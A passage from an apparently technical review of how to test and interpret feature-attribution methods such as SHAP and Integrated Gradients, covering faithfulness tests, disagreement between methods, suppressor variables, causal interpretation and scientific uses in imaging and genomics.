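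The study with two objects is consistent with the basic idea that an explanation has to depend on the model. It is reasonable to reject a method whose map stays the same on a task where it should change, but passing this test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester who can retrain the model can also create a test where part of the correct attribution is known. In the loan example, the tester adds a meaningless form code to the training data and sets it to 1 for 95% of the people who defaulted and 5% of the rest. After training, the tester switches the code for a sample of applicants and reruns the model to confirm that the output changes. The attributions should then give the code substantial credit. As a control, the tester trains a second model with randomly assigned codes, which should get almost no credit.

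Switching the code is essential because a model may learn little from a planted shortcut when other features are good enough, and a low attribution would then be correct. *AttributionLab* avoids this uncertainty by using models whose correct attributions are known, although those models may behave differently from ones in real use. Rao and colleagues' grids of pictures, described earlier, guarantee only that certain pictures could not affect the score.

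A more serious objection is that planted shortcuts are easy to find. A method that scores features separately can easily find a code in its own column or a watermark in one corner, but it might miss a shortcut spread over the whole input, such as a sepia tint. The best reply is to plant a shortcut that resembles the suspected problem. For example, a hospital worried about differences between scanners should alter the contrast of whole images instead of adding a watermark.

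As a control, a random ranking of 20 features puts the planted one first 5% of the time and in the top three 15% of the time.

### The faithfulness violation test

Many tests check whether highly ranked features matter without checking whether they raise or lower the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for the direction. They take the feature x* with the largest attribution in absolute value, w(x*), remove it, and calculate the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

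ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

An attribution violates faithfulness if a feature's attribution score, w(x*), and the drop in the model's confidence when that feature is removed, ΔC, have opposite signs. For example, this happens when a word has a large positive score but removing it makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about pictures. To limit the off-distribution problem, they averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask. The table shows the share of cases with violations.

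| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| The same idea applied across all layers (GenAtt) | not tested | 21.2% |

Integrated Gradients did well on the simpler models but was barely better than random on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In a separate experiment, adding layers to the simpler models generally increased violations.

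Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to methods that cannot show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. Attention weights, for example, are never negative. But their follow-up only partly supports this explanation. On restaurant and business reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 16%, and multiplying it by only the gradient's size reduced it to 15%. The size-only version still cannot show direction, so its improvement must come from ranking a different word first. Multiplying by the full gradient reduced the rate to 2%.

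The transformers in this study are now small and old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still test direction separately, however. Murphy and Shrestha's image tests, described earlier, ranked pixels both with and without signs, and the best method differed between the two rankings. An October 2026 study, discussed below, also measures size and direction separately.

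### A correct attribution that fails the test

A violation does not prove that the method is faulty. Consider

f = 2a − 3ab

at a = b = 1, with a baseline of 0. The output is −1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Adding a first raises the output by 2, while adding it after b lowers the output by 1, so its exact Shapley value is 0.5. Adding b first does nothing, and adding it after a lowers the output by 3, so b gets −1.5. The two values sum to −1, as they should.

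But removing a from the input raises the output from −1 to 0, so a lowers the output here even though its attribution is positive. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions, 0.5 and −1.5, so it has the same problem.

Liu and colleagues' test would miss this because it checks only the top feature, b. Removing b raises the output from −1 to 2, which matches its negative sign. The top feature fails the test if the model is changed slightly to f = 4a + 2b − 5ab. The Shapley values are then 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b, but removing a raises the output from 1 to 2 despite its positive value.

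The calculation is correct for both models. The Shapley value averages the effect of a over both orders, while the test measures its effect only when b is already present. Occlusion with the same replacement value always passes the test, because its attribution and the test result are the same number. When a method fails the test, it can therefore mean either that the method is faulty or that the attribution and the test measure different things.

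The tester can distinguish these explanations by adding the feature to several random subsets of the other features, including the empty subset. If the effect changes sign, as it does for a, the feature interacts with others and the violation may be legitimate. If the effect has the same sign in every subset but the attribution has the opposite sign, a Shapley calculation with that reference is wrong.

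The size of an attribution, like its sign, can differ from the effect of changing the feature. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each, so delinquency and inquiries rank first and second. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing anything else.

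Removing one feature at a time is not always the better guide, because it misses repeated evidence, as in the text classifiers discussed earlier.

### Attributions inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested SHAP using GPT-2 Small, an old language model, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of more interpretable features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used SHAP to attribute the probe's output to individual features. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

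With a linear probe, the size of a feature's attribution had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its measured effect, while the correlation for direction was about zero (−0.054). With a small neural network as the probe, the correlations were 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction. The size correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead drew 20 features at a time, with ten random seeds, none of the correlations remained significant after correction. The linear probe's size correlation still averaged 0.264 over those draws, so the loss of significance probably reflects the small samples.

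This is much weaker evidence that SHAP gets directions wrong than it appears, because the attributions explain the probe, while the measured effects come from GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features matter to the language model. A perfect explanation of the probe could still fail that test if GPT-2 uses the features differently.

A second problem is that the study averaged the SHAP values over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset as the background. For a linear probe, positive and negative deviations from the background mean largely cancel, leaving each feature's weight times the small difference between two sample means. The sign of that difference is mostly chance, so a correlation near zero was to be expected. The probe's raw weights, which avoid this cancellation, had a correlation of 0.410 with direction.

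Attributions for individual sentences are a fairer test of direction. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation between attributions and measured effects was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe. Both correlations are still weak, though this test also has the mismatch between probe and model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test in which the cause of the change was known. They made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by the deletion of the only sentiment word, and 100 that differed by the addition of a short clause containing a sentiment word. They checked how well the attributions picked out the internal features that had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. A low attribution in this setting is therefore poor evidence that nothing important is missing from the sentence.

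### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders, and a simple example shows how. Suppose a model scores how negative a review is. It adds 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "terrible", with no extra for having both, and 0.4 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 1. The two tests rank "awful" and "slow" in opposite orders as explanations of that score.

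Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the chosen word is kept, so a smaller fall is better. The output is 0.6 with only "awful" and 0.4 with only "slow", so "awful" scores better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the chosen word is removed, so a larger fall is better. Removing "slow" lowers the output by 0.4, but removing "awful" changes nothing because "terrible" is still there, so "slow" scores better on this measure.

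Similar reversals occur in real results. Liu and colleagues ran a test on transformers that removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the loss of performance. Raw attention did better than attention × gradient on this test (0.477 against 0.538, where lower is better), but it had far more violations (45.4% against 28.7%). The tests can also agree, as GenAtt came first on all five measures in that comparison. Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

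Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of whether an attribution reflects the model check different claims. They sort eight tests into three groups. The first checks whether the attributions predict changes in output, the second whether the output depends on the chosen features, and the third whether those features are enough to support the output. On this view, no test is best in general, and testers have to justify their choice by the claim they will use the explanation to make.

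This explains the review example well, but it fits Picard and colleagues' results less well. In their results, the winning method could change when the tester used a different kind of blank pixel, and few users have a claim in mind that favours one kind over another. If a setting changes the result and the intended use gives no reason to prefer one value, the test has not shown which method is better.

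### A small set of tests

For most purposes, one or two tests are enough if they match the claim the attribution has to support. Averaging many faithfulness scores would combine measurements of different properties.

| Claim | Main test | Random control | What else could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| These numbers divide the difference from the reference | Infidelity, removing random subsets towards the same reference | Shuffle the attributions among the features | Large interactions that no list of single-feature numbers can describe |
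| These features matter most to the output | Deletion, with at least two replacements | Random rankings; random patches for smooth image maps | Unfamiliar inputs |
| This feature raised the output | Remove it from the input and from random subsets | Random signs | An effect that changes sign with the other features |
| This method can find a shortcut | Plant a similar one and confirm that the model uses it | Chance of a top rank, such as 15% for the top three of 20 | A shortcut that the model uses only slightly |
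| The map depends on what the model learned | Randomise weights, using images with two objects | A map that ignores the model, such as an edge detector | Early layers that are still intact |
| These features carry the information in the data | Removal with retraining, at several levels | Random removal of the same amount | Duplicate features |

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* suggests less demanding checks that can be run first. Changing the top-ranked feature should move the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one by the same amount, and changing a feature with an attribution near zero should move the output very little. If there are no ties, a random ranking passes the first check about half the time. The second check suits attributions meant to describe the effects of changes, but it can wrongly fail a Shapley value, which may be zero because opposite effects cancel.

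The random control should go through the same steps as the real attribution. For a single case, 19 random rankings are a sensible minimum, because an attribution no better than random would beat all 19 only 5% of the time. With only a few features, there are too few possible rankings for this, so the tester should pool many cases and compare the average scores. Comparing several methods also requires a stricter threshold, since testing ten useless methods at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work.

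The tester should choose the replacement values, the number of features to remove and the passing score before seeing any results. If a method passes with one reasonable replacement and fails with another, the tester should report both results. If it does not beat the random control with any replacement, the report should not use the attribution as evidence for that claim.

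## Handling disagreement between methods and recording the result

Two methods can pass tests like these and still give different attributions for the same prediction. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that a single method can also give different attributions when analysts change a setting such as the baseline.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% regularly ran into disagreements between explanations. The interviews also showed what practitioners count as disagreement, which Krishna and colleagues turned into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features in two explanations:

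- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two are rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

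They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to models for four kinds of data: criminal defendants' records (the COMPAS dataset), German credit applications, news articles and photographs. Agreement varied enormously:

| Data | Methods | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs | Rank correlation | Negative for some defendants in 14 pairs |
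| News articles | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 words | Below 0.1 |
| News articles | Gradient and gradient × input | Feature agreement, top 11 words | 0.61 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

Much of this disagreement follows from what the methods compute. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed less. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by feature values.

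Agreement scores also need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. COMPAS has seven features, so two random top-five lists share 71% of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial when agreement is below 75%, which is close to that chance level.

Chance matters even more in a newer comparison. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had language models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They then used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank the explanations by how closely the words that influenced each one matched those that influenced the answer.

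On 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The result concerns rankings of whole explanations, so it doesn't show how often the methods choose the same top word. Sampling error may have contributed to the disagreement, because LIME used only 500 samples per text.

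Methods can disagree even when their faithfulness scores are nearly equal. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) used the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to explain neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that each method ranked first changed the network's decision at nearly the same rate for all three methods, within 0.02 when averaged over six networks. But for one type of network, the gradient gave about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave more than 40% to delivery time windows.

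Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The test altered whole stops, so it cannot establish this for the groups of features. Two methods could get the same score by choosing the same stop, even if they differed on which of its properties mattered. Altering only the time windows and then only the demand would test the disputed claim. The gradient's shares also depend on units. Recording times in minutes instead of hours divides the gradient with respect to time by 60 but leaves the Integrated Gradients attribution unchanged.

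### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

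In their own work, 50% of respondents handled disagreements between methods with ad hoc choices, such as picking a favourite method. Another 36% had no clear way to resolve them, and only 14% mentioned using a measure such as faithfulness.

Picking the most plausible explanation is especially risky because it hides faults in the model. In the newsgroup example, crediting religious words would have looked more plausible than crediting "Posting", but the attribution to "Posting" exposed the classifier's shortcut. An expert's surprise at an attribution is a good reason to investigate the model, but not to discard the attribution.

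### A procedure for resolving disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps. To illustrate them, suppose two analysts explain the loan applicant's score. One reports 1.03 for the missed payment (M) and 0.81 for high debt (D), while the other reports 0.135 and 0.235.

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Here the first analyst explained the log-odds and the second explained the probability. On the probability scale, the first analyst's values become 0.21 and 0.16.
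2. Compare the value functions and references. The second analyst used path-dependent TreeSHAP on a tree that splits on debt first. Switching to interventional values with the same background data gives 0.21 and 0.16 as well.
3. Measure each method's own error by rerunning it with more background rows, subsets or integration steps. If the second analyst's new calculation used only 25 background rows, debt could still come first by chance.
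4. Call the disagreement substantive only if it survives these checks.

In this case, no disagreement remains. But for the earlier function that returns the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree even with the same output, the same baseline and no numerical error.

Disagreement under different choices can reflect the model as well as the choices, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that it "reflects the choices, not the model" is too strong. With a baseline of M = D = 0, Integrated Gradients gives the loan applicant's features 0.4 and 0.3, while occlusion gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The totals differ by 0.2, the extra risk the model assigns to having both problems, and the two methods would agree without that joint effect.

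*GRANITE* (2026) cites correlated features and interactions like this one as the two main sources of disagreement between methods. An analyst can therefore use disagreement to decide where to look for them.

### What to do when the disagreement is real

The best option is to choose the method that suits the question, as described earlier. A faithfulness score can't replace this choice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many faithfulness measures that users still don't know how to proceed.

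Narrowing the question can also remove the conflict. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where interactions or correlations have little influence, so that methods agree within each region. Among past applicants with high debt, for example, a missed payment always adds 0.5 to the risk. With that group's average risk of 0.70 as the baseline, the interventional and conditional rules both give the missed payment 0.10. But debt gets no credit because it doesn't vary within the group, so the result cannot explain why the applicant's risk is higher than the overall average.

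If several methods suit the question, it makes sense to report only what they agree on. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for consensus partial orders, which can leave features unranked when explanations conflict. Agreement is weak evidence when the methods are closely related, such as the gradient and SmoothGrad. An unsuitable method can also remove valid findings from the consensus. For example, removing one word at a time can give repeated evidence no credit, and a consensus that includes this method would then omit that evidence. Analysts should therefore settle on the methods before seeing any results.

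When the methods disagree on a point that a reader would act on, the analyst should not make a claim about that point. Querying the model directly may still help, because the results don't depend on the attribution method.

### Why averaging is a poor default

There is a mathematical case for averaging. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove that, for infidelity and other measures based on squared error,

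error of the average = average of the errors − spread of the methods around their average

The spread is never negative, so the average always does at least as well as its members do on average. In the infidelity test described earlier, Integrated Gradients scored 0.0067 and occlusion scored 0.0133, where lower is better. Averaging their attributions gives 0.45 for M and 0.35 for D, which scores 0.005, better than either method. But these averages sum to 0.8 instead of 0.7, so they no longer divide the difference from the baseline between the features, and they don't give the effect of removing either one.

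The average can also be worse than the best attribution in it. Averaging the correct Integrated Gradients values with the same values swapped between the two features gives 0.35 for each. The average scores 0.0083, worse than Integrated Gradients alone, and no longer shows which feature matters more.

Decker and colleagues improve on the plain average by choosing weights that minimise a particular measure. The table shows how much attributions for VGG16, a standard image network, changed on average after small changes to the input.

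| Attribution | Average change (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|
| Weights chosen for stability | 0.424 |
| Guided Backpropagation, the most stable single method | 0.515 |
| Plain average | 0.596 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.644 |

The gain depends on the chosen measure, and optimising for stability is dangerous. A map that never changes is perfectly stable, so this procedure would give it all the weight. Guided Backpropagation was the most stable single method here, but in some tests its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network.

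Averaging attributions from different methods also requires a common scale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) converts each explanation to a normal distribution with a mean of zero before averaging, but this can reverse signs. Standardised this way, the loan applicant's attributions of 0.21 for the missed payment and 0.16 for the debt become +1 and −1, as if the debt had lowered the risk.

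Averaging can also hide conflicting signs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature v, v and −2v. The plain average is zero, the same as for a feature that every method scores as irrelevant, so the study adds a penalty for sign conflicts. Readers need to know about such conflicts, even though *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) counts it as an advantage that averaging shrinks the scores of these features.

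*Beyond single-model XAI* also averages over three different models, so its result does not explain any one model's decision. Averaging repeated runs of one method on one model is safe because every run estimates the same number.

### A completed record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. No standards body has adopted it. Items 1–3 cover the question, items 4–7 the method, and items 8–10 the evidence.

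A completed checklist can still mislead readers. In their own credit-risk example, Sarpong and Commey record 1,000 reference samples and "no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 could give different values. The checklist also requires only one measure of faithfulness or stability of each kind, so a researcher could try several and report the one with the best result.

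The table shows the completed checklist for the loan applicant. The unnumbered rows add the question, the result, the conflicting versions and the limits, which a reader also needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is this applicant's risk 0.80, when past applicants average 0.43? |
| Result | Missed payment (M): +0.21. High debt (D): +0.16. |
| 1. Model and output | f = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.2D + 0.2MD; probability of default for one applicant with M = D = 1 |
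| 2. Features and display | Two yes-or-no features, not grouped; signed values, not rescaled |
| 3. Reference | All past applicants: 40% with both problems, 40% with neither, 10% with each one alone |
| 4. Value function | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling | Every subset of features and every background record |
| 6. Axioms | The Shapley axioms hold for this value function; they do not guarantee that an attribution matches the effect of a change |
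| 7. Approximation | Exact, with no random seeds; completeness residual of 0 |
| 8. Sanity check | Swapping the model's coefficients for M and D swaps their attributions |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Mean squared error in predicting the average effect of removing M, D or both: 0.0011, compared with 0.0027 if the attributions are swapped. If the debt record is wrong and D is really 0, M gets +0.16 and D gets −0.19. |
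| 10. Known failure modes | M and D have a correlation of 0.6, so filling-in creates too many applicants with only one problem; the equal split of their joint effect is a convention |
| Other versions | Conditional: M +0.195, D +0.175. Causal, if debt causes missed payments: M +0.135, D +0.235. Both features raise the risk in every version, but their order changes. |
| Not shown | What the score would be after a change (queries give 0.30 for M = 0 and 0.40 for D = 0); whether debt or missed payments cause default; whether the prediction is accurate; how the model treats other applicants |

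Most of these entries are the same for every applicant, so a lender can write them once for each version of its model, then add each applicant's inputs, result and case-specific checks.

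## Using attributions as scientific evidence

The record for the loan applicant leaves open whether debt causes default. Scientists often compute attributions because they want to answer questions of that kind, such as which genes drive a disease. They need to keep three claims apart:

- The model uses debt: changing the debt entry changes the output.
- Debt is associated with default: knowing people's debt helps to predict who will default.
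- Debt causes default: reducing people's debt would reduce the number of defaults.

Evidence that a model uses a feature doesn't establish that the feature is associated with the outcome, or that changing the feature would change the outcome. A badly trained model can use a feature unrelated to the outcome, and even when a symptom is associated with a disease, treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

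### From the model to an association

SHAP values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the model and its inputs, not on the true outcomes. If a model returns x₁, then x₁ receives all of the attribution, even if it is unrelated to the true outcome. To claim that a feature is associated with the outcome, researchers therefore need a model that predicts new data well and a measure that compares its predictions with real outcomes.

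Researchers usually call such measures feature importance. Most are global and based on how much the prediction error changes when the model gains or loses a feature. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out what each measure can show. In its example, a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease might ask whether one is informative by itself, whether it adds anything to all the others, or whether a particular set of others could replace it.

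These questions can have different answers. A near-copy of another biomarker is informative by itself but may add nothing once the other is known. Conversely, two yes-or-no features can be uninformative individually but determine the outcome together, as when they are independent coin tosses and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ.

| Question | Measure | What a nonzero value requires before it shows an association |
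|---|---|---|
| Is the feature informative by itself? | Fit a model with only that feature and compare it with a constant prediction | A model close to the best possible |
| Is the feature informative by itself? | Permutation importance: shuffle the feature and measure the rise in error | The feature must be independent of the others among cases with the same outcome |
| Does it add to all the others? | Refit the model without it | Both models close to the best possible |
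| Does it add to all the others? | Conditional permutation: replace it with values that are likely given the others | Accurate replacement values, but any model will do |
| Does it add to a chosen set? | Fit models on that set with and without it | Both models close to the best possible |

Permutation importance is popular, but the condition it depends on rarely holds. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records in which x₁ and x₂ were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but it included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which nearly cancel in unshuffled records. Shuffling either feature stops them cancelling and raises the error, so permutation importance flagged both features. Fitting a model to one feature at a time correctly flagged neither.

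A value of zero is harder to interpret. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average outcome, so a feature that changes only the spread of outcomes can get zero importance. Ewald and colleagues point out that an ordinary statistical test of association can replace the machine-learning model for the question about a single feature, and this is often the better choice.

### Suppressor variables

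A good model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region. To predict well, the model may also need a recording from an unaffected region. This second recording, called a suppressor variable, lets the model subtract the noise that both recordings share.

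In the simplest case, x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the target is the signal. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, then x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂.

The −0.5 reflects only how much noise this case contained. If the noise is −2 instead, the attributions are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. The output is still 1, but the only positive attribution now belongs to x₂, which is unrelated to the target. Averaging the absolute values over many cases doesn't help, because noisier measurements make x₂ look more important.

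The table compares several measures, assuming signal and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first three rows use signal 1 and noise 0.5.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
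| Rise in squared error after refitting without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in squared error from a model with that feature alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the methods in the last two rows assign x₂ zero attribution. The last is the Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a similar two-class problem. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and permutation importance all attributed importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two features was correlated.

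In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that most uses of attributions depend on a method crediting only features that are associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. They also object to common faithfulness tests, because a method scores better on them for crediting x₂, whose removal makes the predictions worse.

One could reply that a method should credit x₂ if it aims to be "true to the model", in Chen and colleagues' phrase. Changing only the entry for x₂ from 0.5 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, so an attribution of zero would misdescribe the function. Haufe and colleagues question whether this model "uses" x₂ in any interesting sense. If the noise itself changes, both entries change together and the output stays the same.

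Both sides are right about different claims. An attribution of −0.5 correctly describes how the function depends on its inputs, and a developer who deleted x₂ as irrelevant would lose accuracy. But a scientist who reported x₂ as a marker of the disease would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues' argument is persuasive for scientific use but less so for debugging, where it is useful just to know which entries affect the output.

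Their preferred remedy, the covariance in the last row of the table, also has limits. It is zero for both features in the coin-toss example, where both matter. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear models by fitting a linear approximation near one case and measuring how each feature varies with the approximation's output. This removes a suppressor if the neighbourhood is wide enough to show how the features are correlated. In a very small neighbourhood, the weights that define it mask those correlations, and the method credits the suppressor again.

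### From an association to a cause

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how suppression can produce a false causal story. A doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams, diabetes is 1 or 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15% have diabetes, whatever they eat. For a glucose reading of 129, the probability of diabetes depends heavily on breakfast:

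| Carbohydrates eaten | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 g | 99 | 139 | 91% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 15% |
| 85 g | 119 | 159 | 0.3% |

A large breakfast can explain a high blood glucose reading without diabetes. A good model learns this, and Shapley values then link more carbohydrates to a lower risk of diabetes. Someone who took that as a causal effect would conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

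Martin and Haufe's remedy changes how the Shapley calculation treats the other features. When it measures the importance of carbohydrates, it treats glucose as if someone had set its value rather than observed it. A glucose level set this way contains no information about diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero importance. The calculation requires a correct causal diagram and assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones.

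No amount of data can replace that diagram in general. In the coin-toss example, the outcome is 1 exactly when the two features differ. The same data would arise if the outcome and x₂ were the independent coin tosses and x₁ were 1 exactly when they differed. In the first case, x₂ could be a gene that interacts with another to cause a disease, while in the second it is noise that scrambles the measurement of x₁. Each record is as likely in one case as in the other, so no attribution method or statistical test can tell the two cases apart. An experiment that changed x₂ could tell them apart, because it would change the outcome only in the first case.

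### When images highlight whatever stands out

In a 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the network turned out to be using the watermark as a shortcut. But image attributions may have a more basic problem, which is that they may reflect what stands out in a picture rather than what the network has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two they reflect.

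Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In a second version, it appeared in half the pictures of each animal, and in a third it never appeared. The network trained on the first version learned to use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

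Five attribution methods hardly distinguished this network from the second one. In all three versions, pixels under the watermark got about twice the average credit, and about average credit when the same pictures had no watermark. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that relative credit, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, also highlighted the watermark.

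The experiment casts serious doubt on routine use of these maps, but it doesn't show that attributions ignore the model. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's attribution, so a watermark that always pushes the output towards "dog" can look the same as one whose positive and negative effects cancel. The second network may also have needed the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture, which would make the watermark a suppressor.

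The default settings probably contributed as well. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour scale, so that bright pixels had low values, Integrated Gradients attributed less to the watermark in the first two networks. This is expected if the default baseline is an image of zeros, which is black on the normal scale and white on the inverted one. But two of the five methods still highlighted the watermark, so the baseline can't fully explain the results. The study also used only one type of network. Adding the watermark to test pictures and measuring the change in output would show directly how much each network relies on it.

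The result matters to medical researchers because brain lesions often stand out in scans. An edge filter would highlight such a lesion, so an attribution map that highlights it may not show that the network has learned to recognise disease.

The same problem can inflate scores on synthetic benchmarks. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides shapes resembling Tetris pieces in noisy images, so the correct pixels are known, and some of its backgrounds act as suppressors. Another benchmark adds artificial lesions to brain scans. Gjølbye and colleagues' method consistently beat its competitors on *XAI-TRIS*, but they tuned every method on images with known answers, which a scientist looking for an unknown pattern can't do. Clark and colleagues also want benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background, so that a method can't score well just by finding edges.

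### Gene regulation

Biologists can check attributions against experiments that switch genes off. For example, they can use CRISPRi to reduce the activity of a chosen gene, then measure how every other gene responds.

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) trained a model on such experiments in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. The study then used gradients to predict the genome-wide effects of blocking TFRC, a gene held out from training. It compared these predictions with clinical and preclinical findings on PPMX-T003, an experimental drug that targets the protein TFRC encodes. The predictions agreed with the findings in five of ten functional categories. The other five, including a stress response that nobody has reported in patients, have not yet been tested experimentally.

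This is a good use of attributions because it turns them into predictions that can fail. But five matches out of ten are hard to judge without knowing how many matches an untrained model's gene list would produce. Categories of gene function are broad, so some matches will occur by chance.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) shows why that comparison matters. It examined Geneformer, a model pretrained on gene activity in single cells. Researchers sometimes read its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. Attention weights aren't strictly attributions, but people use them the same way.

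The study checked these maps against CRISPRi data from more than 640,000 K562 cells. The best of 18 attention layers predicted which genes would respond to a perturbation with an AUC of 0.743, but ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies gave 0.881. Genes whose activity varies a lot tend to respond to many perturbations, so much of what looked like knowledge of regulation didn't require knowing which gene had been switched off. Ranking by variance is a baseline like the edge filter for images, and an attribution is evidence that the model learned something only if it beats a baseline that ignores the model.

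### Cancer medicine

Cancer researchers rarely know which genes matter, so they often test attribution methods on simulated outcomes, as Chen and colleagues did in the leukaemia simulation described earlier. Their simulated drug response was a sum of gene effects plus noise, so the simulation doesn't show how well attribution methods work when genes interact.

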